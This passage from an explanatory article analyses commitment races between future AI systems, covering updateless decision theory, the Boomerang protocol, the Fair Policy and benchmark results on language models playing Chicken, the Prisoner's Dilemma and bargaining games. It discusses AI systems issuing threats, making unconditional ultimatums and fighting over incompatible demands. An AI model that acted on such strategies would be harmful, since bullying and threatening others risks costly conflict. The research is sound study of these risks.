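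Faster verification makes accidental clashes rarer, but it also makes rushing to commit more attractive. If verification takes six minutes instead of an hour, a system that commits at the start has only a 1% chance of a clash under the same assumptions, and its average payoff rises to 59.4.

### Looking first and backing down

In *Taboo "equilibrium"*, DiGiovanni argues that two ways to avoid the clash both give the other side a reason to demand more. A system could read the other's program before choosing its own, or it could submit a program that lowers its demand if the two demands are incompatible.

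Suppose Alice has registered her program on a server that both sides trust, and Bob can look at it before submitting his own. If he looks, he can choose a demand compatible with hers. But Alice can foresee that if Bob looks, he probably intends to adapt to what he finds, so he is more likely than other counterparts to give in. She therefore has a reason to instruct her program to demand more whenever Bob has looked first.

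If Alice's program then demands 80 units, Bob can avoid a conflict by looking, but he gets only 20. If he instead demands 50 without looking, he gets 50 whenever Alice demands 50 or less. Not looking is better on average if the chance of her doing so is above 40%. Depending on how much risk he will accept, Bob may prefer not to look.

Preventing Alice from writing this instruction might not help, because she could watch the server and submit a high demand as soon as Bob accessed it. Bob would not gain much by looking in secret either if Alice expected him to look, since she could set a high demand from the start.

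Now suppose that Bob does not look, but writes a program that demands 60 and drops to 30 if the demands clash. This program avoids the conflict that two fixed demands of 60 would cause. But Alice can write a program that demands 70 from any program that backs down. When the two programs read each other, Bob's drops to 30 and Alice gets 70. Bob can foresee this too, so he may prefer a program that never backs down.

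The Center on Long-Term Risk reaches the same conclusion about its 60% case. Each system could promise to withdraw its demand if it verified that the other had made an incompatible one. But a system might expect its rival to exploit this promise by demanding more, and so keep its commitment unconditional.

DiGiovanni's argument rests on weaker assumptions than Kokotajlo's. It requires only that Bob thinks Alice would probably take advantage of a program that adapts, not that every agent is a bully or a coward. Bob could be wrong about this. If many agents looked at Alice's program and then refused high demands, she would often lose the deal because of her instruction, and she would have less reason to include it.

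### Agents that decide before they learn

Bob might try to look at Alice's program without letting what he sees affect his demand. An updateless agent can do something like this, because it follows the policy that looked best before it got its current information.

Soto explains the idea with a thought experiment called Counterfactual Mugging. Someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks you for $100. If it lands tails, he gives you $1,000, but only if he predicts you would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average. After heads, paying only loses you $100, so most agents would want to back out. An updateless agent still pays, because paying was part of the best policy before the toss.

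Updateless agents can still learn and use what they learn. If the best policy is to press a red button after a red light and a blue button after a blue light, an updateless agent will do that. It acts differently from other agents only when its earlier beliefs imply that it would do better if its later self did not respond to some piece of information.

Updatelessness does fix one problem with hasty commitments. An agent that binds itself to "always demand 60" may have overlooked cases it could easily have foreseen, such as a counterpart that is a simple program and can never accept less than 50. An updateless agent chooses a response to every case it can foresee, so it could plan to settle for 50 against that program and demand 60 elsewhere. It also does not need a way to bind itself in advance, since it will follow its policy anyway.

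An updateless agent cannot plan for possibilities it has never thought of. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, and he expects consequentialist agents to have strong incentives to do it as soon as possible. He once resolved to become updateless himself, and is now glad that he could not bind himself to it. Some researchers have proposed a more flexible version, in which an agent that discovers a new possibility follows the policy it would have chosen if it had known about that possibility from the beginning. Soto thinks this may help identify safer commitments, but he doubts that it removes the underlying problem.

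That problem appears when two updateless agents play Chicken. Each could adopt the policy of demanding 20 if the other demands 80, but if the other can predict this, it has a strong reason to demand 80. Suppose both agents therefore refuse to let their demands depend on each other's. They then choose simultaneously, based only on their initial beliefs. In the version from the first section, if each thinks there is an even chance that the other will demand 20, demanding 80 is worth 40 on average and demanding 20 is worth 35, so both demand 80 and they fight.

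Soto describes a trade-off in which an agent that lets its actions depend more on what it learns about others can respond to them better but is easier for them to exploit. The best balance depends on the agent's initial beliefs about the others. Agents with different beliefs may choose incompatible policies, and an agent that fixes its policy early may be acting on very poor beliefs.

### Disagreement about updatelessness

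Yudkowsky commented on Soto's essay that a rational agent should never need to avoid information. An updateless agent reacts to what it learns exactly as its earlier self would have wanted, so learning cannot hurt it unless another agent specifically punishes it for learning. He thinks an agent that punished learning would only harm itself.

Soto agreed that updateless agents can learn safely, and said he had exaggerated in calling them scared of information. But they still have to decide in advance which information to act on. Punishing others for learning also may not always be self-defeating, because Alice gains by demanding more from those who look at her program, as long as enough of them give in.

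Like DiGiovanni, Soto doubts that greater intelligence would make coordination easy, because the other side becomes more intelligent too. More capable systems would find better ways to reach efficient deals, and also better ways to get a larger share of them. They might improve faster at reaching efficient deals, but he thinks this needs an argument.

Another critic suggested that agents should be updateless about what they observe but should always accept the results of their own reasoning. They would then have no reason to stop thinking and rush into commitments for fear of what they might work out. Soto replied that this would work well if everyone did it. But an agent that refused to follow the rule might be able to exploit those that did, and agents might commit before they had enough in common to agree on it.

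Soto thinks there is a less than 50% chance that most superintelligences could easily reach efficient deals without falling into commitment races. This is a personal judgement about systems that do not exist. He accepts that much strategic thinking is probably safe in practice, and that realistic measures could conceivably shrink the problem to almost nothing. Agents that stake everything on their first guesses might also tend to lose their resources in conflicts, though always adapting could leave agents open to exploitation and cause them to lose resources too.

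### Agreeing to wait

A commitment race looks like a collective action problem. Both agents would be better off if they learned more before committing, but each gains by committing a little sooner than the other. Kokotajlo compares it to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either claiming the larger share of a growing pot or letting it grow. Both do well if they wait, but each wants to claim just before the other does. If this were the whole problem, the agents could solve it with a conditional commitment to delay as long as the other side delays.

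A proposed protocol called Boomerang shows what such an agreement might involve. All parties make their commitments through a shared registry, such as the Ethereum network or an international body, which records when each commitment was published. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay, and the party that made it has one chance to withdraw it before then. In the usual picture of Chicken, by contrast, a driver who commits by throwing out the steering wheel cannot reverse the decision.

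Suppose the delay is one minute, and two drivers get these payoffs:

| | Swerve | Drive straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | -20, -20 | -20, 10 |
| **Drive straight** | 10, -20 | -100, -100 |

Alice publishes a commitment to drive straight. One second later, Bob publishes the same commitment without having seen hers. Before the delay ends, each sends the registry a sealed decision to keep or withdraw it. Because Bob committed second, only he may make his decision depend on Alice's, and he chooses to withdraw if she keeps hers. Alice keeps hers, so when the registry opens the decisions, she drives straight and Bob swerves. Alice gets 10 and Bob gets -20, instead of -100 each.

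The decisions have to be secret. Otherwise, Alice could immediately announce that she would keep her commitment, which would start a new race to announce first. To discourage her from telling Bob her decision privately, the registry lets anyone who knows a decision in advance cancel the commitment.

The delay also gives the drivers time to find a better deal. Bob might offer to stop, publicly admit defeat and pay Alice 1 if she also stops. That would give Alice 11 and Bob -1, so both would gain. An additional rule lets Alice make her decision depend on whether Bob follows through, even though his commitment becomes binding after hers.

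Boomerang could prevent many accidental crashes, but being first is still worth 30 more than being second, so the drivers would race to publish. A lottery for first place would remove that incentive, but a party that expected to win the race would have a reason to reject it. According to the Boomerang proposal, a party with an established advantage in making commitments would probably also oppose Boomerang itself. Boomerang would be easier to adopt before anyone knew who would have that advantage. Agreeing to wait is in everyone's interest, but the parties may still have to bargain over the rules.

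Enforcement is difficult too. Bob could keep his commitment unconditionally and hope that Alice withdraws hers. Either driver could commit outside the registry, or pay a trusted third party to submit a sealed decision that the driver has already announced. The protocol works only if outside commitments are more expensive or less credible, and its author considers this the hardest part. A registry also cannot control when an agent privately settles on a policy, which may happen long before the talks begin.

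An agent could instead delay without anyone else's agreement. Kokotajlo has suggested it might keep studying bargaining in general without thinking in detail about what its rivals will commit to. This could work well if agents can recognise which topics are safe, but they would have to do so before thinking much about them.

### Committing without looking

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, is more optimistic about artificial superintelligence (ASI). It argues that agents don't need to rush to commit. An agent can think for as long as it likes, provided it commits before it reads or simulates the other's commitment and before its own reasoning becomes too complex for the other to simulate.

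On this view, both sides deliberately avoid looking at each other and choose demands that they expect to be compatible. If they ask for slightly too much, they punish each other in proportion to the overlap instead of going to war. In the post's example, each side demands 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, and then another half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Let $x$ be the share that each side ends up with. Then

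$$x = 49-\tfrac{1}{2}(51-x)$$

which gives $x=47$. Each side has lost only a little. More generally, if both demand $D$ per cent, with $D$ between 50 and 66.7, the same rule leaves each with

$$x = 200-3D$$

If both sides demand 55% of the pie, each gets 35%. If both demand 60%, each gets 20%, and if both demand two thirds, neither gets anything.

The additional punishment is meant to discourage greed. Without it, a side could demand 70% at no risk. It would get 70% if the other side demanded only 30%, and would still get 49% if the other demanded 51%. If both sides receive the additional punishment, the side demanding 70% gets only 28% when the other demands 51%. But the more moderate side then gets only 9%, so it suffers more.

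The author first thought that superintelligent agents would guess each other's demands well enough to avoid large overlaps. A day after publishing the post, the author gave the solution a 75% chance of working. The remaining doubt was that agents might accidentally imagine each other accurately enough to be influenced before committing. Three days later, the author reported a "potentially fatal flaw".

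The flaw concerns rivals that have issued an ultimatum and made themselves unresponsive to anything others do. An agent could add an exception to its policy and give in to such a rival if the rival became unresponsive before it could know about the exception. This would avoid a fight without encouraging anyone to become unresponsive in order to exploit the exception. But if many agents added this exception, becoming unresponsive would benefit rivals that did so without knowing about it, and the race could return.

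Another participant in the discussion argued that agents should refuse the ultimatum to deter whoever decided to create the rock. If many unfair bargainers turned themselves into rocks and hid how they had done it, others would start to suspect and refuse every rock. The post's author thought this might better explain how races could end fairly, but was not sure that they would. Deterrence works only if the original bargainer foresaw the refusal, at least roughly, and cared about it.

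The author still defended proportional punishment as a way to keep a small overlap from becoming a disaster. If both successors in the 60% case followed this rule, they would waste 60 of the 100 units, but each would get 20.

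## Would capable AI systems converge on fair demands?

A common answer to commitment races is for an agent to commit to asking for a fair share, and to reject other demands more often the more unfair they are. DiGiovanni calls this the Fair Policy in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. If nearly all capable systems followed it and meant the same thing by "fair", they would have little left to fight about. Yudkowsky expects something close to this among sufficiently smart agents. DiGiovanni thinks the arguments for it are much weaker than they look.

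### The arithmetic of the Fair Policy

Suppose Alice proposes a division of 100 units, and Bob either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Bob thinks an even split is fair. If he accepts every proposal, Alice can keep 99. If he rejects everything below 50, nobody can exploit him, but he and Alice both get nothing if she honestly believes his fair share is 49.9 and offers him that.

*Ultimatum Game*, an online article about this one-proposal game, describes a rule that Yudkowsky suggested to avoid both problems. Bob accepts any offer of 50 or more. He accepts a lower offer only some of the time, so that Alice does slightly worse on average than she would have done by being fair. If she keeps $x$ units, his chance of accepting must satisfy

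$$p(x)<\frac{50}{x}$$

If Alice proposes to keep 60, the limit on Bob's probability of accepting is 5/6. If Bob accepts 83% of the time, Alice gets 49.8 on average and Bob gets 33.2. The table shows the limits for greedier proposals.

| Alice keeps | Bob's chance of accepting | Alice's average | Bob's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | just under 83.3% | just under 50 | just under 33.3 |
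| 70 | just under 71.4% | just under 50 | just under 21.4 |
| 90 | just under 55.6% | just under 50 | just under 5.6 |

Bob keeps his probability of accepting a little further below the limit as the proposals get greedier, so Alice's average payoff falls slightly. He loses much more from this rule than she does, because it is meant to remove her gain, not to hurt her. The rule also works when Bob makes the proposal. If Alice refuses to take less than 60, he can offer her 60 with a probability just under 5/6 and otherwise offer 50, which she will refuse.

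The limit changes if a rejection leads to something other than zero. If Alice gets $d$ when Bob rejects her proposal, he needs

$$p(x)<\frac{50-d}{x-d}$$

If Alice would lose 100 units in a fight, Bob can accept her 60–40 proposal almost 94% of the time and still remove her gain. If she would get 40 from fighting, he has to reject it more than half the time. The less a counterpart minds conflict, the more often the policy leads to it. Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013) adds that Bob also has to consider Alice's other opportunities. A rejection does little to discourage her if she can take the same proposal to someone else who will accept it.

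### Honest disagreement

Suppose Alice keeps 60 because she sincerely believes 60 is her fair share. Bob still has to reject her proposal more than one time in six. If he made an exception for sincere people, others would have a reason to come to sincerely believe in standards that favour them. More than one deal in six therefore fails, even though both mean to be fair.

The outcome is worse if each system's view of fairness favors itself. Suppose each thinks its own fair share is 60 out of 100. Whichever system proposes keeps 60, but the other thinks the proposer deserves only 40 and accepts with a probability just under 2/3. About one deal in three fails, and the average payoffs are at most 40 for the proposer and 26.7 for the responder.

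People easily come to disagree in this way. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments in which pairs of students negotiated a settlement to a lawsuit, based on a real Texas case where an injured motorcyclist had sued for $100,000. Both students read the same file, then privately estimated what a judge had awarded, with a small bonus for accuracy. Delay cost both sides legal fees, and if they had not settled after half an hour, the judge's award applied.

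In one of the experiments, some pairs learned their roles before reading the file. The plaintiffs' estimates were about $18,500 higher than the defendants' on average, and 28% of these pairs failed to settle. Among pairs who learned their roles only after reading, the estimates differed by about $6,900, and 6% failed to settle. All the students had the same facts and a reason to be accurate, so the difference between the groups must come from knowing their role as they read.

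AI systems need not share this bias, though training a system to serve its developer's interests could produce it.

### The case for convergence

DiGiovanni accepts part of the case. He expects fair demands to succeed with more agents because they are in some sense symmetric. A stranger can see that an even split would look the same if the parties swapped places, whereas an agent that demands 70 has to find someone willing to take 30. He also thinks evolution tends to favour agents that care about symmetric fairness for its own sake.

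In his 2013 post, Yudkowsky also argues that agents can't gain by biasing their standard of fairness. An agent whose standard favours itself does worse against someone who follows a policy like Bob's, while an agent with a more lenient standard does worse against those that exploit leniency. Everyone therefore has "an incentive to obey the Galactic Schelling Point". A Schelling point is an option that people choose without communicating because it stands out. If he is right, only honest disagreements remain, and these should shrink as agents get better at thinking about what is fair.

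DiGiovanni agrees that capable agents tend to converge on the most effective methods for many kinds of problem. Yudkowsky makes a related argument from the Prisoner's Dilemma. He says he invented timeless decision theory because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents with common knowledge about each other would be stuck with mutual defection, and he recommends the same suspicion towards commitment races.

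Finally, agents that reason alike might coordinate without exchanging messages. Under logical decision theory, a family that includes Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were also choosing for every agent that reasons the same way. If Alice and Bob reason exactly alike, Alice can expect Bob to demand 60 if she demands 60, and 50 if she demands 50, so she will demand 50.

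In an example from Nate Soares, a market is about to offer one of two trades with equal probability. In one, Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1. In the other, Bob gains $1,000,000 and Alice loses $1. Even if they cannot make side payments, Alice and Bob can both accept whichever trade appears, for an average gain of almost $500,000 each.

### Selection for fairness

The claim about evolution is partly true. Suppose agents in a large population meet in random pairs, and each demands 40, 50 or 60 units. Agents that do better become more common. If almost everyone demands 50, an agent that demands 60 gets nothing and one that demands 40 gets only 40, so the fair demand is stable.

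But there is another stable population, in which two thirds of agents demand 40 and one third demand 60. Both kinds receive 40 on average. A newcomer that demands 50 succeeds only against agents that demand 40 and averages 33.3, so fair demands cannot spread. One meeting in nine is between two agents that demand 60, and these meetings end in conflict. Selection favours demands that are compatible with those already common, so which of the two populations emerges depends on the initial mix of demands.

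Human behaviour in the Ultimatum Game partly supports the case for convergence. In one experiment that the *Ultimatum Game* article cites, responders accepted the following offers out of $10:

| Offer | Accepted | Proposer's average |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 20% | $1.80 |

The even split has the highest payoff, but only by a small margin. The article argues that people behave rather like agents that understand each other's reasoning. For instance, they are much more likely to accept $2 if they know the rules prevented the proposer from offering more, which would be odd if they simply disliked unequal outcomes.

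In the same experiment, responders with high scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a quiz with tempting wrong answers, accepted $5 about 99% of the time and $4 about 92% of the time. A proposer facing only these people would average $5.52 by offering $4 and $4.95 by offering $5, so the better reasoners were slightly exploitable. These percentages were read off a graph, and one experiment with people is weak evidence about AI systems, but it does not support the idea that cleverer agents enforce fairness more strictly.

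The best offer in the ultimatum game varies a great deal across societies. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich et al., 2001) first reported the range of average offers cited earlier, which came from fifteen small-scale societies. Among the Machiguenga of Peru, offers averaged about a quarter of the sum, and responders rejected almost none of them. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some proposers offered more than half and responders often refused, apparently because accepting a large gift there creates an obligation. Differences in market involvement and in how much people gain from cooperating in everyday life explained about two thirds of the variation between groups. A proposer who had learned the game among the Machiguenga would have many offers rejected elsewhere, even if it had reasoned well from that experience.

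DiGiovanni argues that one bargaining method can be more effective than another only against a particular mix of counterparts. Selection may therefore favour different methods in two AI systems if they deal with different agents early on or start with different expectations about whom they will meet.

The Fair Policy also depends on the mix of responders. In the article's example, most responders accept an offer of $3 with 70% probability, so the proposer averages $4.90 from that offer. If more than one responder in fourteen is a "dove" that accepts $3 with 90% probability, a proposer who cannot tell them apart gains by offering $3. The other responders can restore the incentive to offer a fair split by rejecting more often, but then more deals fail over honest disagreements. Even this would not work if more than five in six responders always accepted 40 units out of 100, because the proposer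 would gain by keeping 60 even if all the rest refused every time.

Selection for fairness also depends on what others can observe. DiGiovanni agrees that an agent does well if others treat it better after observing its policy, which rewards a visible commitment to fairness. But an agent gets no such reward for sticking to a fair demand that its counterpart cannot observe before committing, when its own beliefs favour asking for more. He allows that an agent trained where its policy is visible might carry the habit over to cases where it is hidden, since that may be the simplest way to generalise. If the habit makes the agent do worse in those cases, though, selection will work against it. Fair habits therefore seem likely to be common among AI systems that deal with each other often and in the open, but it is much harder to infer how they would behave in a rare bargain where neither sees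 the other's commitment.

### Bargaining before the reasoning is finished

The claim that capable agents find the best methods is most plausible for agents with unlimited ability and time. DiGiovanni replies that a system may have enough power to enter a high-stakes bargain well before it reaches that point, and a commitment race would push it to decide sooner.

One reader asked DiGiovanni why people shouldn't leave such questions to the AI systems, which would have strong reasons to solve them and know the strategic situation first-hand. He agreed that people could safely defer some of the work, but he thinks it complacent to assume that early systems will understand commitment races better than human specialists do. He adds that developers could lock in a mistake on a system's behalf, for example by training it to follow the Fair Policy with no other safeguard.

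Kokotajlo shares the worry about early systems, though he is fairly optimistic overall. In the discussion under *The Commitment Races problem*, he wrote that real agents will probably have acquired defences against exploitation through learning or evolution, and that bullying such agents mostly wastes resources. He thinks competing AGIs would most likely argue, perhaps fight occasionally, and end up with stable norms. Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, was less hopeful because people give in to threats quite often, and systems that learn from people or defer to them might be no better.

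This objection is about timing and leaves open whether systems would converge eventually. It would be much weaker if developers could keep early systems from making irreversible commitments. Without that restraint, we can infer little about the first systems to bargain from what ideal reasoners would do.

### A shared theory is not a shared procedure

Two systems that accept the same decision theory might still make different decisions. An agent's decision procedure is the whole process by which it turns its evidence into a choice, and the theory is only one part. DiGiovanni notes that two followers of one theory could model the bargaining problem differently, find different evidence about other agents most salient, or use different shortcuts to approximate ideal reasoning. They may also have seen different evidence. Every such difference weakens Alice's reason to think that her choice settles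 Bob's.

A weak link may be enough when the temptation is small. Suppose Alice thinks there is a chance $r$ that Bob will make the same demand as she does because they reason alike. Otherwise, she is 90% sure that he will settle for whatever she leaves him, and thinks that he will insist on 50 in the remaining cases. A demand of 50 always succeeds. A demand of 60 is worth

$$0.9\times 60\,(1-r)=54(1-r)$$

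so she prefers 50 if $r$ is above about 7.4%. If she is considering a demand of 90 with the same confidence, it is worth $81(1-r)$, and she prefers 50 only if $r$ is above about 38%.

DiGiovanni suggests thinking of rational agents as falling into several clusters, where agents can predict each other from similarity alone only if they belong to the same cluster. With ten equally common clusters, $r$ would be 10%, which in this example would stop Alice from demanding 60 but not from demanding 90. Linked reasoning could therefore prevent many mild clashes between strangers but still fail when an agent is confident it can take nearly everything.

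AI systems also may not share a decision theory. The usual test case is Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if it expects you to take only that box, and nothing if it expects you to also take a second box containing $1,000. Followers of logical decision theory take only the closed box, while causal decision theorists take both because the contents are already fixed. DiGiovanni cites Bell and colleagues (2021), who showed that under some assumptions a common family of trial-and-error learning algorithms can settle only on policies that take both boxes.

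In response to Soares's trading example, DiGiovanni argues that causal decision theorists could commit in advance to cooperate whenever that helps them, so selection need not eliminate them. If accepting either trade is a good policy beforehand, a causal decision theorist can commit to it too. If Bob starts to follow logical decision theory only when the trade appears, someone still has to explain why his choice and Alice's would be linked.

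Even a shared logical decision theory does not obviously lead to an even split. According to the *Ultimatum Game* article, an agent following this theory would reject any offer below $9 from a causal decision theorist able to simulate it, and the proposer would give in. The article acknowledges that nobody has derived a formal solution from scratch for the case where both agents follow logical decision theory. Yudkowsky's probabilistic rule is an informal suggestion, and his 2013 post assumes what he calls a "magical" definition of the fair outcome. Agents that follow the theory would therefore still need a standard of fairness from somewhere else.

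One critic replied to DiGiovanni that agents do not need linked decisions to justify restraint. Alice could reasonably demand less because she has read Bob's code and seen that he won't accept a high demand, or because she has good evidence that most agents accept only roughly fair ones. But DiGiovanni pointed out that an aggressive agent can use the same reasoning in reverse, by committing to a high demand and expecting others to see that they should ask for less.

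### Whether the other side will adapt

The Fair Policy gives Alice a reason to be fair only if she chooses her demand in response to Bob's policy. But Bob does not choose his policy in response to hers, because he doesn't want her to exploit him. DiGiovanni asks why Bob should be confident that Alice won't reason similarly and make an unconditional demand, expecting many agents to comply.

Derek Parfit described a version of the problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people share an island, and one enslaves the other by threatening to blow up the island. The slave becomes someone who always ignores threats, and since each can see the other's character, the threats stop. One day the master forgets about the change and threatens to detonate the bomb over a coconut. The slave refuses, and both die. A policy of refusing threats protects an agent from those who know about the policy, but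 an agent that commits to a threat early may not know about it.

A similar exchange took place in a discussion of *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk. A defender of probabilistic rejection argued that it doesn't matter if others commit first, since it is not rational to threaten someone who follows this policy. A critic answered that this is true only ex post, because the agent making the threat may have expected its target to follow a different policy when it committed.

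Yudkowsky replies that "commitment races only occur between agents who will, in some sense, act like idiots" when faced with an apparently committed agent. If someone demands $6 out of $10, he accepts with slightly less than 5/6 probability, no matter when they committed. They can't gain by committing earlier, so smart agents have no reason to race.

However, Alice can use the same arithmetic against Bob. Suppose she thinks that 60 is fair for her and 40 for him. When he proposes an even split, she accepts with a probability just under 40/50. He then gets just under 40 on average, so he would do slightly better by adopting her standard. Each policy gives the other side an incentive to change, but neither side will change if both have already committed.

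When a critic raised this kind of symmetry, Yudkowsky denied that superintelligences would compete to be one step more sophisticated than each other. He argued that sufficiently smart agents would bargain in a way that gives nobody a reason to try. He said he would refuse offers from any agent that did try, adding, "Sucks to be them!" The critic agreed that a superintelligence could act this way, but noted that the agent refusing the offer loses money too. The principle that nobody should profit from greater sophistication is a view about fairness, and the critic saw no reason to expect most superintelligences to share it.

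The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. Wei Dai wrote in the same discussion that he had worked on commitment races on and off since 2009 without much progress, and that he was less sure than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists even in theory. Yudkowsky answered that there is "some basic structural issue here which I don't know how to resolve". He had meant to describe properties a solution should have and did not claim to have derived one.

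Neither side has shown how many capable systems would ignore the Fair Policy when choosing their demands. Suppose 95% of systems follow the Fair Policy with the same standard, and 5% demand 60 whatever anyone else does. If they meet in random pairs and a rejected demand ends the talks, about 1.8% of bargains fail. If the 5% demand 90 instead, about 4.5% fail. These failure rates would be excellent for trade deals, but they are much less reassuring if a failed bargain means a war between AI systems. They also assume that the other 95% already agree on what is fair.

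## What experiments with language models show

The dispute about fair demands mostly concerns AI systems that do not exist yet, but researchers can already have language models play Chicken, the Prisoner's Dilemma and other games, and count how often they reach a good outcome. Akata and colleagues found in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2023) that self-interested models could not coordinate effectively. Newer studies cover many more models and games and allow a rough comparison between collective action problems and bargaining problems.

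### Cooperating and matching in one benchmark

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on 1,535 short stories. GPT-5.1 wrote the stories from a catalogue of AI risks, and each has the structure of a simple two-player game. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same choice. The model reads the story from each side separately and recommends an action for each. It gets no messages from the other side and no information about who is advising that side.

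Both sides cooperated in 47% of the Prisoner's Dilemmas. In the concert game, which the researchers call Battle of the Sexes, the two sides chose the same option in 47% of cases. The averages are equal, but individual models differed much more in the first game than in the second:

| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Concert game | Chicken | Pure coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 68% | 92% | 91% |
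| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 44% | 87% | 78% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 40% | 91% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | 57% | 79% | 92% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 50% | 54% | 88% |
| Average of all fifteen | 47% | 47% | 77% | 80% |

The percentages show how often the two choices produced the highest total payoff. In Chicken, that usually means both sides swerve.

Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated with itself almost every time in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so a cooperative disposition can come close to solving that game. No model came close to solving the concert game, and ten of the fifteen matched no more often than if they had chosen at random. A cooperative disposition is not enough there, because each model still has to guess which concert the other will choose. These figures probably understate how well the models could do if they could communicate.

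The models' failures do not seem to come from misunderstanding the games. GPT-5.1 identified the type of game correctly 96.5% of the time, yet two copies of it made matching choices in only 54% of the concert games. Cobben and colleagues also found no clear relationship between a model's general capability and how often it reached the best joint outcome.

### The same games without a story

The researchers then removed the stories and showed fourteen of the models only a table of payoffs, with options labelled "Action A" and "Action B". These averages follow from their results for each model:

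| Game | With a story | Payoffs only |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 50% | 3% |
| Concert game | 46% | 23% |
| Chicken | 77% | 79% |
| Pure coordination | 79% | 97% |

Without the stories about weapons or patients, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma almost disappeared. Claude 4.5 Opus's cooperation rate fell from 98% to zero, so its cooperation had depended on the story and not on the payoffs. Pure coordination became easier, probably because "Action A" is an obvious choice when nothing else distinguishes the options.

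In the concert game, the models now matched much less often than they would have by tossing coins. Claude 4.5 Opus's match rate fell from 68% to 11%. When two copies choose differently, either both are insisting on their own favourite or both are giving way. Insisting seems more likely, since these models had just stopped cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, the models reached the best total about 11 percentage points less often when the stories included numerical payoffs. These results suggest that an AI system's behaviour in a real negotiation could depend heavily on whether it gets a description of the people affected, a spreadsheet or both.

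### Playing against a copy

A model that knows it is facing a copy of itself might do better, since it could expect the other side to reason as it does. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with thirteen models, each told that it was facing a copy of itself. Each copy saw the payoffs, was instructed to maximise its own reward, and gave a probability for each action. The copies played once and could not communicate. The study also rotated the labels, so that a model that habitually chose the first option would not appear to be coordinating.

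A score of 1 means the copies got the highest possible total payoff, and −1 means they got the lowest. A score of 0 means they did as well as in the worst equilibrium that treats both players alike. In the earlier concert game with payoffs of 3 and 2, that is the equilibrium in which each player randomises privately and the two meet 48% of the time.

The researchers class two of the commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, as frontier models. Gemini 3.5 Flash got the best possible total in five of the seven types of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in four types, including Chicken, but only 0.47 to 0.60 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game and the concert game. In the concert game, with payoffs of 3 and 2, a score in that range means the players choose the same concert about 72–79% of the time.

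The other eleven were smaller models that anyone can download. They did best when both copies could succeed by taking the same action. Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B, for example, scored between 0.7 and 0.9 in the public goods game and in the stag hunt, where both players do best by choosing a risky joint project over a safe alternative. Most scored close to zero in Chicken. Some did very badly in the concert game, including Gemma 4 e4B, whose score of −0.88 would mean, with payoffs of 3 and 2, that its copies matched only about 6% of the time. Several also scored below −0.5 in a game that rewards players for choosing different actions. Larger models in this group did not consistently do better.

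Sinishaw and colleagues attribute this pattern to the difference between matching actions and taking different roles. If two copies prefer different concerts and each chooses its own favourite, they end up at different concerts. The same happens if both give way. They would meet if both chose the concert that Player 1 prefers, but then their shared reasoning has to produce a rule that treats them differently, and Player 2 has to accept the worse role.

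When two agents that reason alike divide 100 units, they can make the same choice without conflict by each demanding 50. When they compete for one province, as in *Welfare Diplomacy*, making the same choice means that both claim it or neither does. Reasoning alike therefore helps agents avoid conflict much more when the resource is divisible, unless they can agree on a lottery for an indivisible one.

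Different models can do better together than copies in the concert game. Cobben and colleagues combined recorded choices to estimate what would have happened if different models had advised the two sides. Matching rose by about 6 percentage points on average, and by 22 for GPT-5.2, because an insistent model was sometimes paired with one that gave way. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, fell by 13 points. No model had been told that its partner was different, so these figures do not measure how models would adapt to one another.

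Similarity was also less useful in larger groups. When Sinishaw and colleagues put two or three copies on each of two teams and gave them a choice of three actions, nearly all the small models did worse than they would have in equilibrium. The researchers did not test the two commercial models in teams because it would have cost too much.

### How much models demand

Choosing between two concerts is a very limited form of bargaining. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) also tested how much models ask for. His experiment covered 25 models and 38 games. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the models could see the full history of play.

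Across ten cooperation games, including four versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, average cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas.

Some of this variation arises because the models faced different opponents. Nine frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only against fixed strategies such as tit for tat, while the other sixteen, mostly cheaper models, also played each other. Claude Opus 4.6's partner had cooperated in the previous round 72% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Both models usually returned cooperation and punished defection. If Haiku had met cooperation as often as Opus did, its own cooperation rate would have been about 14 points higher, which would have closed nearly half the gap between the two models. Different opponents don't explain GPT-5 Nano's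 low rate, because it cooperated only 2% of the time even after its partner had cooperated.

The bargaining tests include the Nash demand game, which has the same rules as the earlier 40/60 game, except that each player can demand any part of 100 tokens. When the sixteen models bargained with one another, their average demands ranged from 32% to 51% of the total, regardless of their cooperation rates.

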